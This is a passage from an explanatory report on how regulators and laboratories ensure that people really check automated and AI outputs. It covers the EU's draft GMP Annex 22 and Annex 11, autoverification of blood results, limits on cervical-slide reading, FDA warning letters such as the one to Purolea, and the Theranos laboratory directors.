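| Total rejected | 80 | 80 |
| Catch rate | 95% | 60% |
| Defective vials the inspector misses | 4 | 48 |
| Defective vials the model would miss | 12 | 18 |

The model would triple the number of defective vials that get through if the inspector is the strong one, and clause 4.3 would then rule it out. It would be a large improvement if the inspector is the weak one, but the rejection records can't show which inspector it is.

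To find out, the company mixes 200 vials with confirmed defects into 2,000 good ones and has the inspector check them at normal speed. The inspector catches 150 of the defective vials, or 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 80%. This may overstate how well the inspector does on the line, where defects are much rarer. The process expert can now set a minimum of at least 75% for the model, which passes by catching 170 out of 200, or 85%. If the company had used only 20 defective vials and the inspector had caught 15, the interval would have been 53% to 89%, and the company could not have been confident that a model that caught 85% was at least as good as the inspector.

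Although the model finds more defects overall than the inspector, it may be worse at finding a particular kind. Suppose 20 of the 200 defective vials have hairline cracks, which can let microbes into a sterile drug, and the inspector finds 16 of them but the model finds only 8. The draft allows different acceptance criteria for different subgroups, so an expert could set one for cracks that this model would fail. The expert would also have to compare how many good vials the inspector and the model each reject.

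Suppose the company keeps the inspector and tests the model only lightly, as clause 3.3 allows. An inspector who rechecks only the vials the model rejects may save some good ones but cannot find defects the model missed. If the inspector also wrongly clears 5% of the defective vials the model rejected, the combined catch rate falls from 85% to 81%.

If the inspector instead examines the vials the model passes, and still catches 75% of the defects among them, the combined catch rate rises to 96%. That estimate is probably too high, because the model may miss the same faint defects people miss, and the inspector may look less carefully at a vial the model has already passed. The inspector would also have to examine nearly all 20,000 vials, so the company would save almost no labor.

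When a model sorts vials, both passes and rejections are outputs. Where clause 10.5 calls for review of every output, the inspector therefore has to review the passes too. The clause says only that such a review may be necessary, but on this reading the European draft is still clearer than FDA, which has left open whether a person must clear an AI's finding that nothing is wrong.

### Signatures and audit trails in the revised Annex 11

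The records that clause 10.5 calls for would be kept in computer systems governed by Annex 11, which the inspectors are also revising. The revision strengthens controls on audit trails, electronic signatures and security, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*.

The draft of PIC/S's *Annex 11* requires every user to have a personal account and treats sharing an account that can change data or settings as a violation of data integrity. The login must identify the user with a high degree of certainty, so a smart card alone is not enough if a colleague could borrow it. The commentary *Draft Annex 11, Section 13* explains that the system must also automatically record the date, time and time zone of each electronic signature. *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version*, a comparison by the consultancy ProPharma, lists audit trails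 as mandatory for systems that control processes or manage data.

These controls make it harder to dispute who signed and when but, like those in Part 11, do not show that the signer read the record. The rules on alarms come closer to showing this. Only an authorized user may acknowledge a critical alarm, and they must explain why in a comment. Someone must later review the alarm log to check whether users responded in time and took appropriate action.

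A company could treat an AI model's warnings the same way and get a written reason each time a reviewer dismissed one. It would get no such record for problems the model failed to flag.

### The argument over language models

The draft Annex 22 drew about 1,300 comments, EMA (2026) reported after a February meeting with industry. At that meeting, trade associations asked for a more flexible approach that could allow LLMs in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework. According to Paris (2026) in *European GMP Regulations*, many commenters thought the annex should not prohibit particular technologies at all. They wanted the rules to depend on how critical the task is, what the company uses the model for, and what controls and oversight surround it.

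There is a good argument for this. A frozen model can be repeatable without being accurate, making the same mistake about the same vial every time. Drug makers also already depend on staff, whose behavior varies a lot. Drapeau notes that companies manage this variation with procedures, qualification, monitoring and named responsibility instead of demanding identical behavior every day.

The inspectors' draft gives little justification for banning LLMs, presenting the ban as a consequence of allowing only static and deterministic models. The concerns behind the ban are clearer in the questions EMA put to experts, published on its workshop page, *Good manufacturing practice* (2026). EMA asked how reliably guardrails, meaning controls that block or contain bad outputs, can deal with hallucinations and fabricated data. It also asked about uses where a fault is hard to detect but could seriously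 harm a patient, and about guardrails outside the manufacturer's direct control. Other questions were whether human oversight would still be sufficient, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

Drapeau gives more technical reasons why LLMs fit the draft's controls badly. A company that buys access to an LLM usually cannot inspect the training data, so it can't prove that the data exclude its test cases. The model's explanation of an answer is also generated text and may not reflect how the model reached the answer, which undermines the feature review in clause 8.2. A model can assign a high probability to each word of a false statement, so the "undecided" mark in clause 9.2 may not appear when it is needed. The vendor may also change the model without the company noticing.

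Industry is right that banning AI models by type is crude. But a risk-based approach would rely heavily on human reviewers, and a false report that reads well is the kind of error they are most likely to miss. Companies asking for this approach would have a stronger case if they could show data on how often their own reviewers catch LLM errors.

EMA is reconsidering the exclusion. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, told O'Connell (*What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, 2026) that the drafting group had to decide whether to shift its focus from whether a model is deterministic or probabilistic to how the model affects quality and safety and how the risk can be reduced. EMA held a workshop on the question on June 30 and July 1, 2026. The first day was open, and EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry and professional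 associations for all six topics, with 35 minutes for human oversight and accountability and 20 more for questions. On the second day the drafting group reviewed the contributions in private. Drapeau sees the workshop as a sign that EMA is willing to soften the exclusion, but says this is his own interpretation.

In February, EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but the latest official date is early 2027, given in EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June 16 meeting. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the fourth quarter of 2026 for handing a final text to the European Commission, which is a step before publication. The annex was still a consultation draft on November 4, according to Pharmaceutical Online. The revised Annex 11 has the same handover target. Paris reported that in April its drafting group had sorted the roughly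 2,900 comments on it but had not yet reviewed them in detail.

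## Clinical laboratories, where software already releases results

Hospital laboratories have for years let software release routine blood results that nobody has read, while European inspectors debate whether a person must look at every output of a model. Laboratory staff read only the results that break one of the laboratory's rules. The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, which writes guidelines for laboratories, published its first guideline on this practice, called autoverification, in 2006. In cervical cytology, by contrast, people in the United States still read the smear slides. Federal law limits how many slides they may read in a day and requires that they be tested on how well they read them.

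### One potassium result

*The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes the rules at a Turkish university hospital laboratory that runs about 270,000 tests a month. The software checks each result against all the rules at once. If a result breaks any of them, the software sends it to a specialist and indicates which rule it broke.

Suppose a patient's potassium is 4.6 mmol/L, the laboratory's normal range is 3.5 to 5.1, and the patient's last result, three weeks ago, was 4.2. The hospital's rules for potassium would work as follows:

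| Rule | What the software checks | This result |
|---|---|---|
| Quality control | Are the control samples within limits? | Yes |
| Analyzer flags | Did the analyzer report a clot or another fault? | No |
| Sample condition | Have red cells burst and leaked potassium? | No |
| Measuring range | Can the analyzer measure this value reliably? | Yes |
| Critical value | Is it dangerous enough to call the physician? | No |
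| Consistency | Do related results suggest contamination or delay? | No |
| Comparison with last result | Has it changed by more than 14.4% within 90 days? | No, it rose 9.5% |
| Release limits | Is it within the normal range? | Yes |

The software releases the result of 4.6, and the physician sees it before anyone in the laboratory does. If the previous result had been 3.9, the rise would have been 18%, and the software would have held the new result even though both values are normal.

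Laboratories call the comparison with the last result a delta check. The hospital calculates the limit for each test from two kinds of ordinary variation:

largest expected change = 1.96 × √2 × √(*a*² + *w*²)

Here *a* is the variation in the laboratory's own measurements and *w* is the normal variation within one person, both in percent. The √2 accounts for variation in both the old result and the new one. With the factor of 1.96, ordinary variation stays within the limit 95% of the time, so about one comparison in 20 will exceed the limit when nothing is wrong.

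One of the consistency rules is meant to detect contamination with EDTA, an additive in some blood tubes that contains potassium and binds calcium. If EDTA gets into the wrong sample, the potassium appears too high and the calcium too low. A potassium above 7 together with a low calcium, magnesium or alkaline phosphatase triggers the rule. The software already holds any potassium above the normal range, so this rule mainly helps the specialist see what may have gone wrong. Slight contamination that raised a low potassium of 3.0 to a normal 4.0 would not trigger it. Only the delta check would be likely to stop that result, and it requires a recent earlier result for comparison.

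After the hospital introduced these rules, the software released 71% of results by itself. It released every result for only 21% of tubes, because one tube often supplies many tests and a specialist has to look at the tube if any of its results breaks a rule. If a tube supplied five unrelated tests that each passed 71% of the time, all five would pass only 18% of the time. The median time to a result fell by 12 minutes for routine tests and 6 minutes for emergency tests, and the share of results that missed the laboratory's time targets fell from 6.4% to 5.8%. These gains are modest and come from comparing one month before the change with one month after it at a single hospital, though Çinpolat reports no major changes in staff or equipment.

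In other laboratories, the share of results that software releases depends on where the laboratory sets the limits. At a second Turkish hospital, 77% of results passed when the limits were the normal ranges, and 85% passed when the limits were wide enough to include 96% of the hospital's past results (Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues, 2022, *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results*). Potassium results passed only 64% to 68% of the time.

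### Approving the rules instead of the results

A specialist used to decide whether to release the 4.6 result. Now someone decides in advance that the software may release any result that passes the eight checks. In the hospital Çinpolat studied, that decision covers about 190,000 results a month.

Croatia's *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025) require the laboratory manager to approve every criterion for automatic release. They also call for a team that monitors the system daily and a way to stop automatic release at any moment. According to *Management of postanalytical processes in the clinical laboratory* (López Yeste, Izquierdo Álvarez and colleagues, 2021), ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, also requires the criteria to be defined, documented and approved. The standard requires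 the report to identify the person who reviewed the results and authorized their release. On an automatically released report, that may be someone who approved the criteria but never saw the results.

Unlike a specialist's mistake on one potassium result, a faulty rule affects every patient whose result it should have stopped, so the laboratory has to test its rules. In *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2021) report that staff at the Chinese laboratory company KingMed tested 833 rules for 30 tests and had to delete 51. Human error in writing the rules caused most of the failures. Some rules never produced a warning because a letter had the wrong capitalization, a fault nobody would notice from the warnings that did appear.

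A rule that works may still be too lenient, so KingMed also tests each set of rules as a whole. The software marks a report as acceptable, but a person still reads it and decides whether to release it. The software counts the reports that people release unchanged, and when the count reaches a target, such as 3,000, it starts releasing reports itself. If a reviewer changes a report because a rule was wrong or missing, the count returns to zero. This testing showed that the limits for urea were too wide and that the rules for cortisol, a hormone that rises and falls over the day, did not account for the time of sampling.

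The method is sensible, but if the reviewers approve 3,000 reports without reading them, the software passes the test regardless of how good its rules are. KingMed also reports that the system has released more than 3.5 million reports without a clinical complaint. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because a physician who receives a wrong but plausible potassium result has little reason to complain.

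### How software compares with human reviewers

Ünlü Gül and colleagues gave 328 patient reports to seven experienced reviewers. The software had released 255 of the reports and held 73. Each reviewer agreed with the software on 79% to 88% of the 328 reports, but much of that agreement would occur by chance, since the reviewers and the software both released most reports. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.39 to 0.63.

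The reviewers differed at least as much from one another. The strictest would have held 95 of the 328 reports and the most lenient 33. Of the 255 reports that the software released, each reviewer would have held between 6 and 45. Nobody established which reports were wrong, so the study can't show whether the software or any of the reviewers caught more of the errors. It does show that the effect of replacing a human reviewer with software depends on which reviewer is replaced.

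A larger study used a panel as the standard. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination*, took 20,996 reports from 20 Chinese hospitals. At least two experienced technologists had to agree on each report, and the expert panel then approved the decision. The panel would have held 1,808 reports. The researchers compared those decisions with an old set of rules, based on expert opinion, and a new one with limits drawn from past results:

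| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the software released | 10,394 (49.5%) | 15,511 (73.9%) |
| Reports left for people to read | 10,602 | 5,485 |
| Share of the panel's 1,808 holds that the software also held | 89% | 76% |
| Released reports that the panel would have held | 203 | 442 |

Zhu and colleagues describe the new system as comparably effective and much more efficient. It is clearly more efficient, since staff have about half as many reports to read. But the number of released reports that the panel would have stopped more than doubled. The laboratories avoided 21 readings for each additional report of this kind they released. That may be a good tradeoff if most of the 442 reports involved small oddities and a bad one if many involved serious errors. The counts alone do not distinguish these cases. Whoever approves the new limits accepts that tradeoff for every patient.

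### Blood from the wrong patient

In roughly one sample in 1,300 to 3,500, the blood comes from someone other than the person named on the label. Laboratories call this "wrong blood in tube". The potassium result may be an accurate measurement of another patient's blood, so controls, flags and measuring limits can't detect the mistake. The main remaining check is to compare the result with earlier ones from the patient named on the label.

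A potassium result is poor evidence of whose blood was tested. Rimac and colleagues compare how much each measurement varies within one person with how much it varies between people. The ratio is 0.74 for potassium and 0.27 for creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove. Another person's potassium will therefore often look like the patient's own, but their creatinine is more likely to stand out. The potassium result of 4.6 in the example could have come from another patient and still have passed every rule.

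Models that analyse several results together have detected errors better than people in tests. In *Identifying mislabelled samples*, laboratory staff correctly classified 77.8% of samples as swapped or not, compared with 92.1% for a neural network and 86.5% for a simple decision tree. The review *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control* describes an earlier statistical model that beat 7 of 11 laboratory experts at spotting deliberately altered blood sugar results.

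*Decision support or autonomous artificial intelligence?* (2021) describes a follow-up experiment in which staff saw the neural network's output and then made the final decision. In it, 51 volunteers from Australian public hospital laboratories reviewed 510 sets of results, half of them with simulated swaps. They saw the patient's current and previous results, the network's prediction and its confidence, and they knew that the network was about 92% accurate.

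| | Network alone | Staff deciding with the network's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 92.5% | 81.2% |
| Swapped samples detected | 90.6% | 73.7% |
| Correct samples accepted | 94.5% | 88.6% |

The network was wrong on 38 sets, and the staff corrected only 8 of them. The overall figures imply that the staff also wrongly overruled it on about 66 sets. Years of experience made no difference, and the staff did worse than the network even on the cases where its confidence was lowest.

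The staff often disagreed with the advice, and were usually wrong when they did. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because the volunteers had no training with the tool, could not look at the sample or call the ward, and may have felt they were competing with the machine. They also saw far more swaps than they would at work. But on this task, a rule that simply required one of these volunteers to sign off would have made the average result less reliable.

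People would still be needed in practice. Suppose a laboratory ran the network on 100,000 samples, 50 of them swapped. At the experiment's rates, the network would detect 45 swaps and raise about 5,500 false alarms. Someone would have to check labels or draw new blood before acting on any alarm. *A Machine Learning Model for the Routine Detection* (2023) cites the high number of false alarms as one reason earlier models were unsuitable for routine use. Its own model ran on a hospital's routine blood counts for 22 weeks and flagged five samples a week, few enough to investigate properly.

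Routine work does not reveal how many swaps both people and software miss. The pilot study *How many mislabelled samples go unidentified?* tested for them independently by comparing the blood types of samples with the same patient label. If the types differ, at least one label is probably wrong. This test misses swaps between people with the same blood type.

### Daily limits for reading cervical slides

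Congress passed CLIA partly because of press reports about laboratories whose staff read cervical slides too fast and missed cancers. A slide holds many thousands of cells. Only a few may be abnormal, and a tired reader can easily miss them.

The resulting regulation, section 493.1274, which OMB.report reproduces, sets a maximum of 100 slides per person in 24 hours. The reader must spread them over at least eight hours, or just under five minutes a slide, and someone who reads for only four hours may examine 50. A technical supervisor sets a lower limit for any reader whose performance calls for it, and reassesses it at least every six months. New York State's proposed pathology standards, from the Wadsworth Center (2026), would set the limit for cervical and other gynecologic slides at 80, or six minutes each.

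The same regulation requires a second qualified person to rescreen at least 10% of the cases that the first reader called negative. The laboratory chooses some of them at random and others from patients at high risk, and it may not report the selected cases until the rescreening is complete. The rescreened slides count toward the second person's daily limit, so nobody can rescreen on top of a full day's work.

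Rescreening 10% of negative cases can't find most missed lesions. Suppose a reader has called 5,000 cases negative and is wrong about 10. A random tenth of the cases will contain one of those errors on average, and about a third of the time it will contain none. CLIA therefore also requires that when a patient turns out to have a high-grade lesion or cancer, the laboratory look again at any negative slides it still has from her previous five years. These slides are much more likely to contain a missed lesion than slides chosen at random, but the laboratory reviews them only after the patient has developed the disease.

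CLIA also requires everyone who reads cervical slides to take a proficiency test each year, whereas in most specialties the laboratory is tested as a whole (in bacteriology, for example, the eCFR gives a minimum score of 80%). The yearly test has 10 slides and a pass mark of 90%, and calling a high-grade lesion normal is enough to fail. Someone who fails twice needs further training, and a colleague must re-examine all their slides in the meantime. After a third failure, this time on a 20-slide test, they must stop reading cervical slides until they have completed at least 35 hours of formal education and passed a new test.

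Ten slides are too few to measure skill precisely. If each slide counted equally, a reader who was right 95% of the time would fail about 9% of the tests, and one who was right 85% of the time would pass more than half. Even so, these rules go much further than the European draft, which calls for companies to monitor reviewers but doesn't specify how. Part 211 doesn't limit how many batch records a quality reviewer may approve in a day or require that reviewers be tested with known errors.

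### Slides that a machine has scanned

Imaging devices now scan many cervical slides and select the areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. The reader looks at those areas under the microscope and must go through the whole slide if anything looks abnormal. Otherwise, the reader may report the slide as negative without examining the rest.

According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, FDA, CMS and the College of American Pathologists (CAP), which accredits laboratories, agreed on how to count such slides toward the daily limit of 100. Under that agreement, a slide counts as half if the reader looks only at the selected areas and as one and a half if a full review follows. A reader who examines 100 scanned slides and fully reviews 20 of them therefore counts 70 toward the limit. If no slide needed a full review, the reader could examine 200 in a day, at less than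 two and a half minutes each, where the device's instructions permit it.

The half-slide count is accurate only if looking at the selected areas takes half the effort. It also gives the reader an incentive to accept a slide as negative, since a full review uses three times as much of the allowance. Elsheikh and colleagues (2010) found that accuracy fell significantly when readers using one such device went above 100 slides a day, so a workload can be legal under the half-slide count and still be too heavy.

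When a reader calls a slide negative, they have checked only the cells the device selected. The laboratory relies on the device not to have missed abnormal cells in the rest of the slide. The firm whose AI agent flags 12 entries in a batch record relies on the agent in the same way for the other 988. Cytology at least has a partial remedy, because a second person reviews some of these negative slides.

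Since March 2026, CMS has no longer allowed people to review digital cytology slides outside the certified laboratory, according to CAP Today's *In support of remote cytology workflows* (2026). A group of pathology directors objected that laboratories had already validated and widely adopted remote review.

### What CLIA and accreditors require for AI

CLIA has no separate requirements for AI. A director who adopts an AI tool has the same duties as for any other method, including making sure staff are competent to use it. These duties fit autoverification well, because the director can read the rule that holds a potassium result after a 14.4% change and judge whether it is reasonable. A neural network has no such rules to read, so a director who approves one has to rely on how it performed in testing.

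Accreditors have somewhat more specific requirements. Jin and colleagues note that CAP's checklist requires laboratories to test autoverification systems before use. Newitt reported that CAP also revised its checklist section on digital pathology, partly to keep up with algorithms and AI. In December 2025, CAP announced the 2025 edition of its checklists, which contains further updates on digital pathology (CAP, 2025).

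The federal advisory committee on CLIA approved recommendations on AI and machine learning in April 2024, according to CDC's *CLIAC Recommendations Table* (2025). The trade publication Dark Daily reports that the government eliminated the committee in 2025, so the committee can't follow up on them.

In July 2026, CMS and CDC published a request for information on updating the CLIA regulations. The agencies ask how laboratories use AI to interpret slides and other results, and how they verify the software. They also ask whether companies that interpret genetic data or digital images without ever handling a specimen need their own CLIA certificates, as Discoveries in Health Policy's *CMS RFI* (2026) explains. A certificate would require the company to have a laboratory director responsible for its work. Innolitics' *CMS Is Reopening the Boundary Between AI Medical-Device Software and Clinical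 Laboratories* (2026) advises companies to establish who reviews, approves and releases the final result, because a contract that calls the product "software only" does not determine who is doing the testing. The request creates no new duties, and comments closed on September 14.

Professional bodies disagree about whether CLIA should address AI explicitly. The Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM, 2026) wants it to, and wants experts to agree on standards for validating AI. CAP wants the regulations to stay neutral about technology. Its *CLIA’s future is on the table. See our recommendations* (2026) argues that pathologists must oversee laboratory AI and that AI cannot make a diagnosis or be responsible for decisions about patients. CAP also warns that laboratories can't properly validate or monitor a system if the vendor withholds essential information as proprietary.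 That warning weakens the case for leaving the rules unchanged, since a laboratory director has little power to make a vendor disclose anything, but a regulation could require disclosure.

### The ruling on laboratory-developed tests

Many laboratories design tests for their own use, and some of these tests now include AI. In 2024, FDA issued a rule that would have phased in its medical device requirements for these laboratory-developed tests. On March 31, 2025, a federal court in Texas struck down the rule, finding that the law on devices does not give FDA authority over these testing services. FDA restored the earlier wording of its regulation in September 2025.

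A laboratory that trains a model to interpret its own test therefore does not face the FDA review that the rule would have introduced. CLIA still requires it to establish how accurately and precisely the test measures its target, but does not require proof of clinical validity, meaning evidence that the result identifies or predicts the patient's condition. For that, physicians and patients depend more heavily on the laboratory director's judgment, and on accreditors and any state rules. The ruling does not free vendors in the same way, because software they sell to laboratories can still be a medical device.

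CMS and CDC asked about this gap in their July request, which mentions clinical validity as a possible additional performance measure. Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* also lists standards for laboratory-developed tests among the main subjects. A bill in Congress, H.R. 8890, would go further. According to Discoveries in Health Policy, it would place these tests under CLIA, require reasonable assurance of both analytical and clinical validity, and cover software that runs outside the laboratory. Laboratories would also have to report serious test errors, and the tests would appear in a public database. Outside review would generally be optional, so the laboratory would remain mainly responsible for showing that its test works.

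## What inspections and warning letters have found

American and European rules mostly leave firms and laboratories to make sure that signatories check what they sign. An inspection is one of the few times an outsider compares the signed records with the work behind them. FDA investigators can examine batch records and raw test data and question staff. They give the firm a list of the problems they saw, called a Form 483, and FDA may then send a warning letter.

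### Purolea Cosmetics Lab

Purolea made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, and sold some of them for shingles and genital herpes without FDA approval. FDA investigators inspected the plant from October 28 to 30, 2025. In its warning letter of April 2, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), FDA reported their findings and demanded that a person clear any AI output.

Most of the letter has nothing to do with AI. The investigators saw insects, filth, leaves and clutter in several areas, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area directly to the outdoors. The firm released its drugs without testing them for microbes. It also failed to test its ingredients adequately and relied on suppliers' certificates without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. Some of the ingredients were at high risk of a contaminant that has caused fatal poisonings. (FDA removed its name from the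 public copy.)

The quality unit had not made sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release, or that the firm had procedures and followed them. The firm had told investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations, and had used AI to create its specifications, procedures and master production or control records. FDA found that the firm had not reviewed these documents for accuracy and GMP compliance. It cited this under the same violation, as a failure of the quality unit's duties under section 211.22(c).

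Purolea also distributed its drugs without doing any process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably produces a drug that meets its specification. A tablet maker might do this by making several full-size batches and testing tablets from the beginning, middle and end of each run. When the investigators pointed this out, the firm replied that it did not know about the requirement because its AI agent, in FDA's paraphrase, "never told you it was required".

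Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time FDA sent the letter. FDA asked how the company would verify the quality of unexpired products still on the market, and advised it to have a qualified consultant audit the whole operation if it started making drugs again.

### What the Purolea case is evidence of

FDA did not identify any mistakes in the documents the AI wrote. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer at Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, called the AI's work "completely inaccurate" in an interview for *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026). That may be true, but the letter establishes only that nobody reviewed the work properly. The only specific failing it connects to the agent is that the agent did not mention process validation, and FDA did not publish what the firm had asked the agent to do. An agent asked for a mixing procedure could write a good one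 without mentioning validation.

It is also unclear from the letter whether anyone signed the AI's documents, so the case could involve either missing approvals or rubber-stamping. Either way, no real review took place, and there is no sign that a reviewer once read AI drafts carefully and gradually stopped. The case therefore can't show how quickly careful review declines.

In *What You're Not Told by AI*, Hubmayr nevertheless presents Purolea as an example of automation bias. He argues that reviewers look less carefully at a document that seems complete and professional, and that such a document can omit something as basic as process validation without an obvious gap. The firm did take its agent's failure to mention a requirement as a sign that there was none, which fits part of the definition. But Hubmayr's argument assumes there was a reviewer, and ignorance explains this case at least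 as well. Richardson's explanation was that nobody at the firm knew enough about GMP to recognize when the AI was wrong.

If that is right, a signature alone would not have helped. A quality unit representative who had never heard of process validation could have read and cleared every document and still missed the omission. FDA's demand for human clearance depends on the separate requirement that staff have suitable education, training or experience.

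In NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI*, compliance consultant Asa Waldstein suggests that staff should be able to defend the "what and why" of a quality document. An inspector could test this by asking the person who approved the tablet specification to explain the limits it sets. A signatory who could not answer would have had trouble judging whether the AI's limits were sensible.

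Richardson recommended that manufacturers use a closed system so they know which source materials the AI draws on. She guessed that Purolea had used an ordinary commercial tool. Better sources would make omissions less likely, but someone would still have to notice any that remained.

### Other letters that mention AI

NutraIngredients counts the Purolea letter as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention artificial intelligence but does not name the other three. Two of them almost certainly went to makers of health apps.

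In February 2025, FDA wrote to Exer Labs, a Denver company whose Exer Scan software it had classed as a medical device. According to FDA's *Exer Labs, Inc* (2025), the company treated the software as exercise-measuring equipment, which is generally exempt from FDA review before sale. But its website advertised AI that could screen for and diagnose disorders of the muscles, joints and nerves, including Parkinson's disease. The exemption does not cover that use. The company also had no procedures for design controls, complaints, quality audits or training.

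FDA's letter *SeniorLife Technologies, Inc* (August 2025) concerns an app with AI "agents" for mobility and cognitive health. One agent gave a five-minute iPad test that was supposed to detect early signs of Alzheimer's. The company had also registered the app as exercise-measuring equipment and falsely described it as "FDA Approved" in app stores.

The third may be a letter to Whoop, which makes a fitness band. The law firm Hogan Lovells discusses it and the SeniorLife letter as part of FDA's enforcement against AI-enabled health software, but the Whoop letter may not mention AI.

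In the Exer and SeniorLife letters, AI was part of the product, and FDA objected that the companies were selling it without authorization. Neither letter is about a person approving a record that AI had written. Morgan Lewis describes the earlier AI letters generally as disputes over whether a system was a medical device. Of the letters identified, only the one to Purolea bears directly on human signatures.

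Global Key Solutions, which sells regulatory data, published a separate count in *The Prevalence of AI in FDA Correspondence* (2026). It searched warning letters and inspection reports for the phrase "Artificial Intelligence" and found five documents up to April 2026. Each contained eight or nine observations, one of which was about AI. The others included more serious and familiar problems, such as unapproved devices or missing microbial tests. The search would have missed documents that mentioned only "machine learning" or the name of a chatbot.

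FDA issued 695 warning letters in 2025, according to *US FDA CDRH Warning Letters Review 2025* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The Exer and SeniorLife letters make up about 0.3% of them. That percentage is a poor measure of how often AI causes trouble in regulated work, because many of the letters went to sellers of tobacco or food. Even letters about drugs may not involve manufacturing records. Bioprocess Online (2026) describes 11 about promotional material and two sent only because firms had failed to register and list.

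FDA learned about Purolea's AI agents because the firm told the investigators. Part 211 does not require firms to mark which documents software drafted. If another firm's AI wrote a procedure and a manager approved it without reading it, the signed procedure would look ordinary to an inspector. The small number of warning letters is therefore consistent with either very little unreviewed AI work or a great deal of it.

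### Checks that people recorded but did not make

People were signing for work they had not done long before they had AI to write for them. Three days of questions exposed Purolea, and a few questions also exposed a microbiologist at Laboratorios Jaloma, a Mexican maker of over-the-counter drugs. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA warns drugmakers for GMP and BIMO violations, records refusal* that the microbiologist had recorded that routine samples had been collected, then admitted to investigators that nobody had taken them.

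A second reviewer reading Jaloma's records would probably not have caught this, because a well-invented entry looks the same as a true one. The reviewer would have needed evidence independent of the microbiologist's account, such as the sample containers or the incubator's log. A quality reviewer who sees an AI agent's report but not the weighing records behind it has the same problem. Jaloma also failed to ensure that only authorized staff could change its master production and control records, so even an honest approval might not have applied to the version in use. FDA put all the factory's drugs on an import alert in April 2026.

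FDA found that the quality assurance unit at HealthPartners Neuroscience Center in Minnesota had failed to compare the final report of an animal study with the raw data, as it was supposed to. FDA also found that the report did not record the deaths of two male rats. A signature is meant to catch this kind of error, which took no special expertise to find. Anyone who used the laboratory's files to compare the number of animals at the start with the number at the end would probably have noticed it.

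In other cases, staff compare documents that can't reveal the problem. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that a drug maker using contract manufacturers told FDA it would compare the results on each contractor's certificate with the specification before releasing the product. FDA replied that this did not replace the firm's duty to evaluate, audit and monitor the contractors. If a certificate gives the strength of the painkiller tablets as 499 mg and the specification allows 475 to 525 mg, the comparison shows that the result is within the limits, but not whether anybody measured it.

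FDA also told Purolea that it regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer. Hubmayr concludes that contracts between drug firms and their suppliers are now incomplete unless they cover the use of AI. Without such terms, a firm that receives a certificate cannot know whether an analyst or an AI agent prepared it, or who reviewed it.

Finally, a check can detect a problem and still not stop a product. FDA's *KC Pharmaceuticals Inc* (2026) reports that the company failed media fills, which are trial runs of sterile filling with nutrient broth, in June, September and November 2024 but continued to make and release sterile drugs. At Medline, a large supplier of medical products, the company's own tests found objectionable bacteria in finished drug samples nine times between June 2023 and August 2025, and FDA faulted it for repeatedly failing to deal with the contamination. Better detection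 would not have solved either problem, because the tests had already found both.

### Theranos's laboratory directors

The best-known case from clinical laboratories, that of Theranos, came out in court. The California company claimed to run many blood tests from a few drops of blood. Four of its former laboratory directors testified at the 2021 federal fraud trial of its founder, Elizabeth Holmes.

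Sunil Dhawan, who became director of Theranos's laboratory in November 2014, was the dermatologist of the company's president, Ramesh Balwani. Dhawan estimated that he worked five to ten hours in total for Theranos between then and the following summer. Lynette Sawyer, a co-director for about six months in the same period, testified that she never visited the laboratory. The company sent her documents electronically, and she signed them remotely.

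Sawyer's absence did not in itself break a rule on visits, because CLIA's six-month minimum took effect only in December 2024. A director can read procedures from home, but someone who works ten hours in more than half a year has little time to read them, look at the validation data behind them and find out whether staff follow them.

The director before them, Adam Rosendorff, did look at the results. He testified that he repeatedly raised concerns about inaccurate tests with Theranos's management and felt pressure to vouch for tests he did not trust. He resigned in 2014. His testimony suggests that having an attentive director would not have been enough, because the company continued testing patients despite his warnings.

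CMS inspected Theranos's laboratory in late 2015 and found problems serious enough to put patients in immediate jeopardy. The laboratory's failures included not meeting the requirements for its director. Theranos later voided two years of results from its own testing device, after physicians and patients had already received them.

The Theranos case shows that a laboratory can hold a certificate and have a qualified person's signature on its procedures while that person does almost no oversight. It was an extreme case, and it can't show how other laboratory directors behave. The jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors, not patients. Without the trial, the public would probably not know how few hours Dhawan worked.

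*Clinical Lab Quality* (2006), an audit for Congress by the US Government Accountability Office, is broader but much older. It concluded that there was not enough data to identify the extent of serious quality problems in laboratories. It also found that inspections differed from state to state, so a state that reported few serious problems might have had good laboratories or lenient inspectors.

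### How often inspectors cite quality units

FDA publishes yearly counts of the observations its inspectors record on Form 483. For years, one of the most frequent observations at drug makers has been that the quality unit's responsibilities and procedures are not in writing or that staff do not fully follow them. This is good evidence that weak quality units were a common problem before AI agents existed.

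It is much weaker evidence about signatures, because the yearly totals combine, under the same observation, firms that never wrote down who approves a label and firms whose reviewers approve batch records without opening them.

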